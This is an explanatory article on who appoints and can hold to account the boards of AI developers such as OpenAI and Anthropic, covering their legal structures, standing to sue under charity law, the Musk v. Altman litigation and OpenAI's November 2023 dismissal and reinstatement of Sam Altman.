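# Who the boards of nonprofit-controlled AI developers answer to

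## What does it mean for a nonprofit to control an AI company?

OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence. They sell their products as other software companies do and have taken very large sums from investors, but investors do not choose most of the directors at either company. A nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, while a trust chooses most of the directors of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The founders of both companies thought that advanced AI could do great harm as well as great good, and they doubted that a board under ordinary commercial pressure would hold back when it should. Their solution removes much of stockholders' usual influence over the board, but it is much less clear who has influence instead.

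### Boards, votes and ownership

A board of directors is the small group at the top of a corporation that appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. It also approves decisions too large for managers to make alone, such as a merger, but leaves daily operations to others. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, recently had an interim chief executive, and GeekWire reported that its board was looking for a permanent one with both scientific depth and experience managing nonprofits. Bill Hilf, who spoke for the board, acknowledged that few people have both.

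In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors with one vote per share, so whoever owns more than half of the shares can choose the board and thereby control the company. But a corporation can also issue several classes of stock and give one class the right to elect directors, regardless of how much of the company its holder owns. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that after the October 2025 restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. The Foundation nevertheless appoints every member of OpenAI Group's board and can replace any of them at any time. Control is even more separate from ownership at Anthropic, where the trust elects directors through special stock that carries no economic rights, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

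The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake is its share of OpenAI Group's financial value, and it appoints all of the company's directors. A scholar of nonprofit accountability, writing in The Conversation in February 2026, argued that with a 26% stake the nonprofit board had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. That does not follow, and the same article notes that the Foundation appoints all the directors. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, a review of the restructuring by campaigners who had opposed OpenAI's original proposal, raises a better-founded concern. It interprets the restructuring as giving the Foundation the sole right to appoint directors but only a non-exclusive right to remove them, so someone else might be able to dismiss a director whom the Foundation wanted to keep.

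Control through appointments is also indirect. Suppose that a trust or foundation wants to stop a product release that the chief executive favours. If its only power is to choose directors, it cannot give the order. It has to persuade the directors to stop the release, and if they refuse, it has to replace enough of them to change the majority, after which the new board can instruct the chief executive or dismiss him. Anthropic's trust is in this position: NDTV Profit points out that it has no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. (OpenAI has a partial exception, since a committee of the Foundation's own board can halt a release.)

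In Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025), Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, questioned whether a nonprofit's purpose could go on governing a subsidiary if the nonprofit did little more than appoint people and decide whether to go public. Axios added that directors of the for-profit company will be paid and will have a financial incentive to maximise profits, whoever nominated them. This seems right, but how much it matters depends on whether the nonprofit learns in time that something is wrong and is then willing to replace people.

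### The legal forms

A nonprofit corporation has a stated purpose and no owners, and it may not distribute its profits to the people who control it. It can charge for its work and finish the year with money left over. Ai2, for instance, can pay its researchers salaries, but if one of its projects earned a fortune, no director could take a share of the profits. A nonprofit's mission is the charitable purpose written into its founding documents. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

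A nonprofit has no owners to elect its directors, so sitting board members often choose their own successors. This is called a self-perpetuating board, and the OpenAI Foundation has one. When Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became a director in September 2026, no stockholders voted on him because the Foundation has none.

Directors of both nonprofit and for-profit corporations owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the organisation and, in a charity, for its purpose. A director of a charitable hospital would breach this duty if she steered its building contract to her own construction firm at an inflated price. That case is clear, but the duty is harder to apply when a director sincerely believes that a profitable and risky product serves the mission.

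A nonprofit may own a business that has investors. In the simplest version, the nonprofit owns the business outright. The Conversation gives the example of *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, a newspaper owned by the nonprofit Lenfest Institute. OpenAI used a more complex structure from 2019 to 2025. Its for-profit arm was a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns and was to give the excess to the nonprofit. According to The Conversation, Microsoft's share of future profits was capped at 100 times its initial investment, or $100 billion on $1 billion. Microsoft got no seat on the nonprofit's board. This is the usual practice, because investors who helped choose a charity's directors would have an obvious conflict of interest.

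OpenAI and Anthropic both now use the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ..."

On its own, the PBC form is weaker than its name suggests. The board decides how to weigh the interests against one another, and stockholders elect the board, as in an ordinary corporation, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. A company can also give up the status. xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, incorporated as a PBC in Nevada in 2023 and dropped the status in May 2024, according to state records found by CNBC and described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Few people seem to have noticed,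 and a year later OpenAI still cited xAI as an example of a PBC when explaining its own plan to become one. Anthropic's trust tries to make up for the form's weakness. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that Anthropic added a class of stock for the trustees to the basic PBC, so that people with a different outlook from the investors' would eventually choose a majority of the directors.

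### Why founders wanted these forms, and why they still needed investors

The motive is clearest when safety and revenue conflict. A company may have a model that would sell well but that its own tests suggest is dangerous, while a competitor is close behind. Stockholders who can replace the board may well press for the release. A board that they cannot replace is freer to refuse. OpenAI's tax filings for 2022 and 2023 described its mission as building AI that safely benefits humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." OpenAI has since dropped both "safely" and the clause about financial return. Anthropic told prospective investors in 2026 that its public-benefit purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a cost to stockholders in the near term. On the day its shares began trading, Amodei wrote that the company would take as long as necessary to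 be confident that its systems were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Hindustan Times reported the message in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Such a promise is easy to make on that day, and a better test would be whether Anthropic actually gives up a release.

But AI developers need enormous amounts of capital. By the time of its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports these figures, and also that the share offering raised $81.3 billion, or $107.3 billion including a private sale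 of stock to six technology companies. A single supplier, SpaceX, was charging Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Donors seem unlikely to cover bills of this size.

Investors who supply such sums can ask for changes in return. In late 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would have turned the money into debt unless the company converted to a more traditional structure without profit caps. The following spring, Altman said that raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company" (Fortune, 2025). The mission does not clearly limit the pursuit of profit. As Axios observed, OpenAI's for-profit arm can always argue that it needs more revenue to pay for engineers and computing, because humanity gains nothing if a purely commercial rival dominates the field. Directors who accept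 that argument can approve almost any profitable step and believe they are serving the mission.

OpenAI's history is largely a series of attempts to satisfy both needs. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that meant to make its findings public and royalty-free. In 2019 it set up the capped-profit company to raise money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Microsoft's total investment passed $13 billion by 2024. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to the post within a week. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would remain in control. On October 28, 2025, it announced the present structure, in which the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation.

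The founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, also sought the legal structure of a nonprofit, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put in. This account comes from unnamed sources in a press report quoted in an online forum post, *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the talks in April 2021 and left the review of DeepMind's work to an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*

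### Who picks the directors now

DeepMind has since moved closer to its parent company, Google. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over its daily management, reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some engineers feared the laboratory would lose its separation from Google. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy, but even on Google's account, DeepMind has that autonomy only because Google allows it.

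xAI has also become part of a larger company. SpaceX, Musk's rocket business, acquired it on February 2, 2026, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out how voting would work once SpaceX shares traded publicly. Class B shares carry ten votes each, against one for the Class A shares on sale to the public, and Class B holders separately elect a majority of the board. In a letter of protest the Council of Institutional Investors (2026), an association of large investors, put that majority at 51% and concluded that Musk would control the election of the entire board.

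It is less clear who appoints Ai2's board. Ai2's *About us* lists the directors but not the person or body that selects them. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen established the institute in 2014. Jody Allen, the trustee of the Paul G. Allen Trust, is a director, and GeekWire reports that another Allen entity, the Fund for Science and Technology, supplies major funding. These ties show the estate's influence over the board, but not who has the formal right to appoint directors.

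| Developer | Legal form | Who picks the directors | Most recent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a controlling nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors; the Foundation's directors choose their own successors | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| Anthropic | PBC, traded on Nasdaq | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on the other three | The Tech Portal, November 2026 |
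| Allen Institute for AI | Nonprofit corporation | No published rule; Allen-linked figures sit on the board | Ai2, undated |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a for-profit corporation | Elon Musk, through his SpaceX votes | Council of Institutional Investors, June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Unit of Google | Google runs it as a unit; Alphabet's stockholders elect Alphabet's board | Nolan, August 2026 |

A conventional for-profit company does not necessarily have an accountable board. In a letter described by Fortune (2026), overseers of investment funds calculated that SpaceX's share structure would give Musk 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity, and that he could lose his posts only by voting against himself. Where ownership is spread more widely, directors answer to the stockholders for the company's financial performance, and dissatisfied stockholders can vote them out.

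OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but the public has no vote at the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic's trustees are supposed to weigh the public's interests, but the public does not choose them. Calling such a board "accountable" therefore means little without specifying who can judge it, what standard they apply, and what they can do if the board falls short.

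## Who can hold a nonprofit board to account when it has no shareholders?

Stockholders in an ordinary corporation can discipline its directors by voting them out or by bringing a derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, usually because the directors who ought to sue are the ones who did the harm. They can also sell their shares, and a falling price makes it cheaper for an outsider to buy control and install a new board. Stockholders can often accept an outsider's offer even if the directors object.

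A nonprofit corporation has no shares, so nobody outside the board votes on the directors unless the organisation has chosen to have voting members. There is no share price to fall when the organisation performs badly, and a bidder can deal only with the board. In 2025 Musk made an unsolicited offer of $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI rejected it, as NDTV Profit reported, and Musk had no stockholders to take the offer to. Nonprofits are partly meant to work this way, since a board that has to sell to the highest bidder will struggle to put a mission first, but the same structure also protects bad boards.

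What remains is the lawsuit, and only a short list of people have standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court.

### What the ban on distributing profits leaves open

*The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, gives the standard account of why nonprofits may not distribute profits. It starts with a problem Hansmann called "contract failure," in which people cannot check what they are paying for. Someone who gives $100 to feed people in a distant country will not see whether the food arrives. If the charity had owners, they could deliver $60 worth of food, keep the rest, and probably never hear a complaint. The ban on distributing profits removes most of the reward for cheating, so donors have some reason to trust an organisation they cannot inspect.

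The ban on distributing profits gives managers less reason to save money, because they cannot keep what they save, so a nonprofit may become slack. The ban also does not stop every kind of enrichment, because a director who cannot receive a dividend can still steer a contract to her own company. And it does very little to prevent drift from the mission, because a nonprofit laboratory could move most of its safety researchers onto commercial products without paying its directors anything.

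The ban also weakens when the nonprofit controls a business, because employees and investors can lawfully profit from their stakes in the subsidiary. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024), the nonprofit law specialists Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz pointed out that directors still owe their fiduciary duties to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes. They also thought that even the most careful structure would achieve nothing if directors neglected those duties. In practice, accountability therefore depends heavily on who can sue a neglectful director.

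### The attorney general

Directors of a charity must use its assets for its charitable purpose. Using them for anything else is, roughly, a breach of charitable trust. California's *Government Code section 12598*, as published by Public.Law, gives the state's attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. The attorney general can sue to stop or correct a breach and to recover damages, and can ask a court to remove directors for fraud, dishonesty or gross abuse of authority. The attorney general can also intervene in some suits brought by others.

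The California Attorney General's main difficulty is the number of charities he supervises. In a 2022 brief to the state's supreme court in *Turner v. Victoria*, he put the number of organisations under his supervision at "well over 100,000." Chief Justice Guerrero's 2023 opinion for the court put it at more than 110,000 registered charities, with over $850 billion in assets. Other states have the same problem and fewer staff. In *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016), Cindy Lott and colleagues counted only about 355 full-time-equivalent staff in state charity offices nationwide, and many offices had less than one full-time post.

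The OpenAI Foundation is so large that even a state office that ignores most small charities has good reason to watch it. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* put the company's value at $852 billion in May 2026, so the foundation's 26% stake comes to about $220 billion. That is roughly a quarter of the assets that the court attributed to all of California's registered charities together. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring and obtained commitments in return for not objecting.

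Regulators can notice OpenAI more easily than they can monitor it. A state lawyer may understand a property sale but have no idea whether a laboratory rushed the safety tests on a new model. Horwitz told Axios that when nonprofits and for-profits act together, the entity should pay for its own oversight, "because the entity has all the money." She drew the lesson from nonprofit hospitals that had merged with for-profit ones. The idea seems sensible for AI developers too, provided the overseer does not depend on the developer's goodwill for next year's budget.

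An attorney general can also decline to act. In a 1964 case before the Supreme Court of California, a minority of the trustees of an osteopathic college wanted to stop the majority from changing how the college operated. The attorney general had concluded that the change would not harm the public interest and declined to sue. He had also not granted the minority trustees status as relators, private people whom the attorney general authorises to sue in the public's name, usually at their own expense and under his control. Becoming a relator is the only route open to a member of the public with no connection to the charity, but it requires the consent of the attorney general who has decided not to sue.

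Delaware's attorney general also has authority over OpenAI, because OpenAI incorporated there. According to Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, Delaware courts regard a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's own purposes, so a board cannot simply redirect them to another good cause. Under Delaware's corporation statute, the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse of its powers. But that would be an extreme response to most disputes about a mission. Axios suggested that California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, may be better placed to oversee the company's daily conduct.

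Voters in both states elect their attorney general, so the public has some influence over OpenAI's board, but it is very indirect. A voter unhappy with the board would have to care more about charity supervision than about crime or consumer fraud, and then find a candidate who agreed.

### Directors, members and the tax authority

People inside a charity usually learn of misconduct first. Under section 5142 of FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*, a breach of charitable trust can be challenged in court by the corporation itself, a member suing in its name, a director, an officer, or a person with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets. All of them must notify the attorney general. The section does not list ordinary donors, customers or the public the charity is supposed to serve.

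*Turner v. Victoria* shows what can happen to a director who sues. Debra Turner sat on the board of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, a charity named after her late partner. She was the only director to oppose a settlement with his disinherited son, which eventually cost $15 million including taxes. In May 2017 she sued her four fellow directors for breach of charitable trust and self-dealing, among other things. At the board's election that November, the four nominated and seconded one another, and nobody nominated Turner. The trial court then dismissed her claims because she was no longer a director. The court of appeal agreed, comparing her to a stockholder who loses the right to pursue a derivative suit after selling her shares.

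The state supreme court reversed this in 2023. Guerrero reasoned that if losing a seat ended the case, directors accused of wrongdoing could escape the suit by voting the plaintiff off the board. She also rejected the comparison with stockholders. A stockholder who has sold their shares no longer gains if the company wins, but most charity directors are unpaid volunteers who joined because they cared about the cause, and they may still care after they leave. It took six years to establish that Turner could continue her case, and the court did not decide whether her colleagues had done anything wrong.

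The ruling makes it safer for a dissenting director to sue, but she has to be on the board when she files. If she resigns in protest and then consults a lawyer, she has probably already given up the right to sue. She also has to be willing to spend years in litigation against people she knows, with nothing to gain personally.

A nonprofit's voting members, if it has any, are the closest equivalent to stockholders. For example, members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, elect its directors. California lets 20 members, or fewer in a small organisation, ask a court to remove a director for serious misconduct. Delaware law mostly puts the members of a nonstock corporation, meaning one without shares, in the place of stockholders. But the charter and bylaws determine who the members are and what they vote on, so the founders can keep these powers within the board. The OpenAI Foundation's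 directors choose their own successors, and no outside membership can vote them out.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, can revoke a charity's tax exemption and can tax insiders who receive excessive benefits. It also requires exempt charities to commit any assets left after dissolution to other charities or to government. These powers work reasonably well against someone who takes money but are poorly suited to a board that neglects its mission, because the IRS cannot replace the directors, and revoking the exemption punishes the charity along with them. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz expected the "depleted budgets" of state and federal regulators to make it hard for them to weigh in effectively on OpenAI.

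### Why public benefit corporation status does not fill the gap

OpenAI Group and Anthropic do have stockholders, and as PBCs they must balance those stockholders' interests against the public's. But members of the public can't sue to enforce that duty. Under Section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, only stockholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares can do so. For a company listed on a national exchange, the threshold is the lower of 2% or $2 million worth of shares. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the stated public benefit.

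At a valuation of $852 billion, the 2% threshold for suing an unlisted OpenAI Group is worth about $17 billion, so only the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and a few other very large investors could hope to sue without joining with others. If a developer were listed on a national exchange, an investor with $2 million of its stock could sue alone. A wealthy person who cared about AI safety could therefore buy enough stock to bring a claim, although it would be odd for the public to depend on such an investor to enforce a promise made to the public.

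The claim would still be hard to win. Under section 365, directors satisfy their duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. Suppose a PBC releases a model after its safety team asked for three more months of testing. If the directors read the team's memo, considered the competition and had no personal stake, a court would probably leave the decision alone. Most investors with enough shares to sue would also presumably prefer the revenue to the delay.

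### A donor in court: *Musk v. Altman*

Donors have traditionally had little say over their money after they give it. The 1959 edition of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, barred the settlor, the person who creates a charitable trust, from suing to enforce it without some special interest. The 2012 edition allows the settlor to sue. California courts had already moved in this direction in 2005, when they let a foundation sue the University of California, Los Angeles, for allegedly failing to appoint a qualified person to the professorship in heart and chest surgery that the foundation had endowed.

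Musk's case against OpenAI was a much larger test. He co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office space. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, in federal court in Oakland. He claimed they had broken a charitable trust by turning an open, nonprofit laboratory into a closed, commercial one. He also alleged fraud and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he sought to have Altman and Brockman removed, the for-profit company dismantled and up to $150 billion returned to OpenAI's nonprofit.

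In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring while Elon Musk's lawsuit continued. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. But she thought that if a trust did exist, fairness would favour Musk. Fortune (2025) interpreted her as strongly indicating that she would then be inclined to stop the for-profit company from escaping the nonprofit's control.

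In her ruling of January 15, 2026, reproduced in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the judge rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor could not enforce a charitable trust. She held that Musk had standing both as the settlor (the person who creates a trust) and because he had a special interest in how OpenAI used the gifts. OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had paid through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity that legally owns the money and takes the donor's advice on where to send it. The judge thought this made no difference here, since Musk had advised the gifts and the intermediaries had made them. She added that otherwise many charitable trusts would become much harder to enforce.

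OpenAI's remaining objection was that section 5142 did not apply to a Delaware corporation. The judge rejected this too, because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, had its main office there and had allegedly committed the breach there. This part of the ruling may matter well beyond Musk's case, because many companies and charities incorporate in Delaware and operate elsewhere. On her reasoning, those based in California cannot avoid the state's rules on who can sue by incorporating in Delaware.

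Standing to enforce a trust matters only if a trust exists. A gift for a specific purpose may create one, but a gift for a charity's general purposes does not. Musk said he gave on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. OpenAI's lawyers said the money came without conditions. The judge left that dispute for trial, along with whether Musk had sued in time.

Both sides had evidence. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his private notes, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit," while he and Altman were assuring Musk that they were. But Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk replied to neither, but asked OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new company. In September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft." Musk answered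 that he could not have known the full extent of the change until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. No evidence suggested that Altman had told him the details of the profit cap, or told him that OpenAI had moved substantially all of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the for-profit.

On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, so he needed to show that he had neither discovered the alleged breach nor had reason to discover it before August 2021. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the litigation, explains that jurors had to answer the timing question on the verdict form first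 and stop if they found a claim late. They therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Nor does the verdict endorse the view of two law professors who testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm.

The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* concluded that the case left donors' standing unresolved. This is true in that no appeals court has ruled on it in this case and another judge could disagree. But the January ruling was a reasoned decision in favour of a donor, and the verdict did not overturn it. There is more uncertainty about which gifts come with enforceable conditions. A future donor to an AI nonprofit would be wise to write the conditions down and have the charity sign them.

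The time limit for suing does not start until the plaintiff has reason to know of the wrong, so successful secrecy would delay it. Musk therefore overstated the problem when he complained that the outcome lets people loot a charity if they keep quiet about it for a few years. Gradual change made in public seems harder to deal with. Over about four years, OpenAI created a for-profit arm, took Microsoft's money, licensed its technology and then took more money. A plaintiff may have little harm to point to at the first step, and may be too late to sue by the time the direction is obvious.

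Musk's side immediately promised an appeal. On May 19 he asked the court for a separate final judgment on the claims he lost, because antitrust and other claims were still pending and would ordinarily delay an appeal. The judge formally adopted the verdict the next day. According to Mondaq, whose account runs to at least August 10, she had not yet granted the separate judgment and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. She had also appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. Raffi Melkonian, an appeals lawyer, told Gulf News (*Statute of limitations*, 2026) that appeals against jury verdicts are "very hard to win," particularly on a question of timing that the trial judge has already reviewed.

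Musk was also an unusual enforcer because he had launched xAI, a direct competitor, before he sued. California's attorney general had declined to join his suit, and in April 2026 OpenAI asked both attorneys general to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior." Musk's motives as a competitor do not make his claims false, and few other donors could have paid for such a case. Still, it is uncomfortable if enforcing a charity's public purpose depends on a rich person with his own reasons for wanting the charity to lose.

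### If a board approves a contract that enriches a director

Suppose the board of a California nonprofit AI laboratory agrees to pay $120 million for computing power that would cost $100 million elsewhere. One director owns half of the supplier and has not told her colleagues.

The finance staff might notice the price, and an auditor or another director might discover who owns the supplier. The laboratory's public annual tax return should list transactions with insiders, but it appears many months later, and readers may not know what the computing should have cost. A journalist could publish the story and an employee could report it to the attorney general, but knowing about the deal would not by itself give either of them the right to sue.

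Any director or officer could sue, as could the attorney general or a relator he approved. A donor who had given money specifically for computing might have a case on the reasoning of the January 2026 ruling, but one who had given to the laboratory's general funds probably would not. If a for-profit subsidiary of the nonprofit had signed the contract, the subsidiary's stockholders could bring an ordinary derivative suit. Their interests would coincide with the charity's, since both would lose $20 million.

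The director concealed her stake, so she cannot use the defence that disinterested colleagues approved the contract with full knowledge of it and reasonably concluded that they could not get better terms. A court could order her to repay what the laboratory lost, remove her from the board and bar her from re-election for a time. If the laboratory was a public charity, the tax authority could charge her 25% of the $20 million excess, or $5 million, and a further 200% of the excess if she failed to return it.

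Cancelling the contract would be harder. Under section 5142, a court can do so only if every party to the contract is part of the case, no party has paid or relied on it in good faith without notice of the trust restriction, and cancellation is fair. The supplier would struggle to show that it didn't know of the restriction, because the director owned half of it. If she had instead held a small stake in a large public company, and that company had already built the data centre without knowing of the restriction, the laboratory might have to keep the contract and seek the money from her.

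Suppose instead that the price was fair and no director had a stake in the supplier, but the board used the computing to rush out a product that one director considered dangerous and contrary to the mission. The same people could sue, but without a hidden interest or an overpayment to point to, they would have to persuade a judge that the majority had acted in bad faith, had failed to take reasonable care, or had abandoned the charity's purpose altogether. If the majority had held a meeting, heard the objection and recorded that revenue from the product would pay for safety research, the majority would probably win.

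## What happened when OpenAI's board used its power in 2023?

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The directors had the legal power to do so, no stockholder could vote them out for it, and their largest investor had no seat on the board. By November 22, without a lawsuit forcing them to, they had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were giving up their seats.

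### What the 2019 structure allowed

OpenAI created its for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, in March 2019 as a limited partnership, in which investors supply money and a general partner makes the decisions. The nonprofit owned the general partner, so the nonprofit's board controlled the business. Microsoft later took a minority stake in a company one level further down, which the board controlled in the same way. According to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, that company advised investors in its operating agreement to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation."

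OpenAI (2019) announced that all investors and employees would sign agreements putting the mission first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. These rules dealt well with directors' conflicts of interest but did much less about people outside the board, since an employee who had agreed that the mission came first could still resign.

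The profit cap limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. The Conversation applied the same multiple to Microsoft, but Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not in the first round and that OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's limit. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, made public at the *Musk v. Altman* trial, gave a target return of $92 billion on a $13 billion investment, or about seven times. From 2025 the target would grow by 20% a year, doubling in under four years.

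David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, took the jury through the 2023 terms. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports his figures. OpenAI would have had to make $275 billion to pay everyone's target return, including $6.08 billion, or about 2%, for the nonprofit. Only then would the nonprofit receive the excess, and the annual increases would keep raising that threshold. So the cap, which OpenAI removed in 2025, would have sent large sums to the nonprofit only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable.

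### How the board shrank to six

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined that November. By March 2019 the board had eight directors, three of whom worked for OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Sources disagree about one of the five outsiders. OpenAI's page now lists Shivon Zilis, while TechCrunch named Sue Yoon in its 2019 report.

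| Date | OpenAI executives | Other directors |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | Adam D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Holden Karnofsky, McCauley, and Yoon or Zilis |
| November 2023, before the vote | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, McCauley, Helen Toner |
| November 2023, after the settlement | None | D'Angelo, Larry Summers, Bret Taylor |
| March 2024 | Altman | D'Angelo, Summers, Taylor, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo |

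In 2019 the outsiders on OpenAI's board could outvote the executives five to three. By November 2023 each group had three members, so the outsiders needed an executive's vote to dismiss Altman. The three outsiders were McCauley; D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora; and Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Sutskever cast the fourth vote. In sworn testimony on October 1, 2025, published in part as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year but had thought it infeasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam," and got one after several members left in quick succession. The board chose its own members, and nobody outside OpenAI had any say in its makeup. It had not replaced most of those who left, and so had, more or less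 by accident, become able to dismiss its chief executive.

The four were not especially close. Sutskever said he had seldom interacted with Toner or McCauley in 2023. In October, Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, and he told Altman at one point that he supported removing her from the board or asking her to leave.

Sutskever took his complaints about Altman to the three outside directors, who asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo as a disappearing email. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not send the memo to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear."

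### From the dismissal to the settlement

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. They also removed Brockman, the chair, from the board. He had not known that the meeting was taking place. In its public statement, OpenAI (2023) said the reason for Altman's removal was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The statement gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive.

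The statement said Brockman would stay on as an employee, but he resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) cited a report that three others had also left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had about a minute's notice before the news became public, according to an Axios report cited in Confino's *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (2023).

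McCauley testified that the directors heard over the weekend that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup," according to The Mendocino Voice's description of her deposition (2026). By Saturday Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers preparing papers for a new company that could employ the two men and anyone who followed them. Sutskever avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know about Microsoft's plan at first, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

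OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. As Sutskever remembered the meeting, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her position was not absurd for a director of a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity rather than to keep a particular company alive, though it was perhaps unwise to say so to worried executives. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think the board was facing them.

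The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. The idea had some basis in OpenAI's own commitments, since OpenAI had said in its 2019 announcement that it was willing to merge with a "value-aligned organization" to avoid a competitive race. Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic joined a call with the board. Sutskever opposed the merger and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly.

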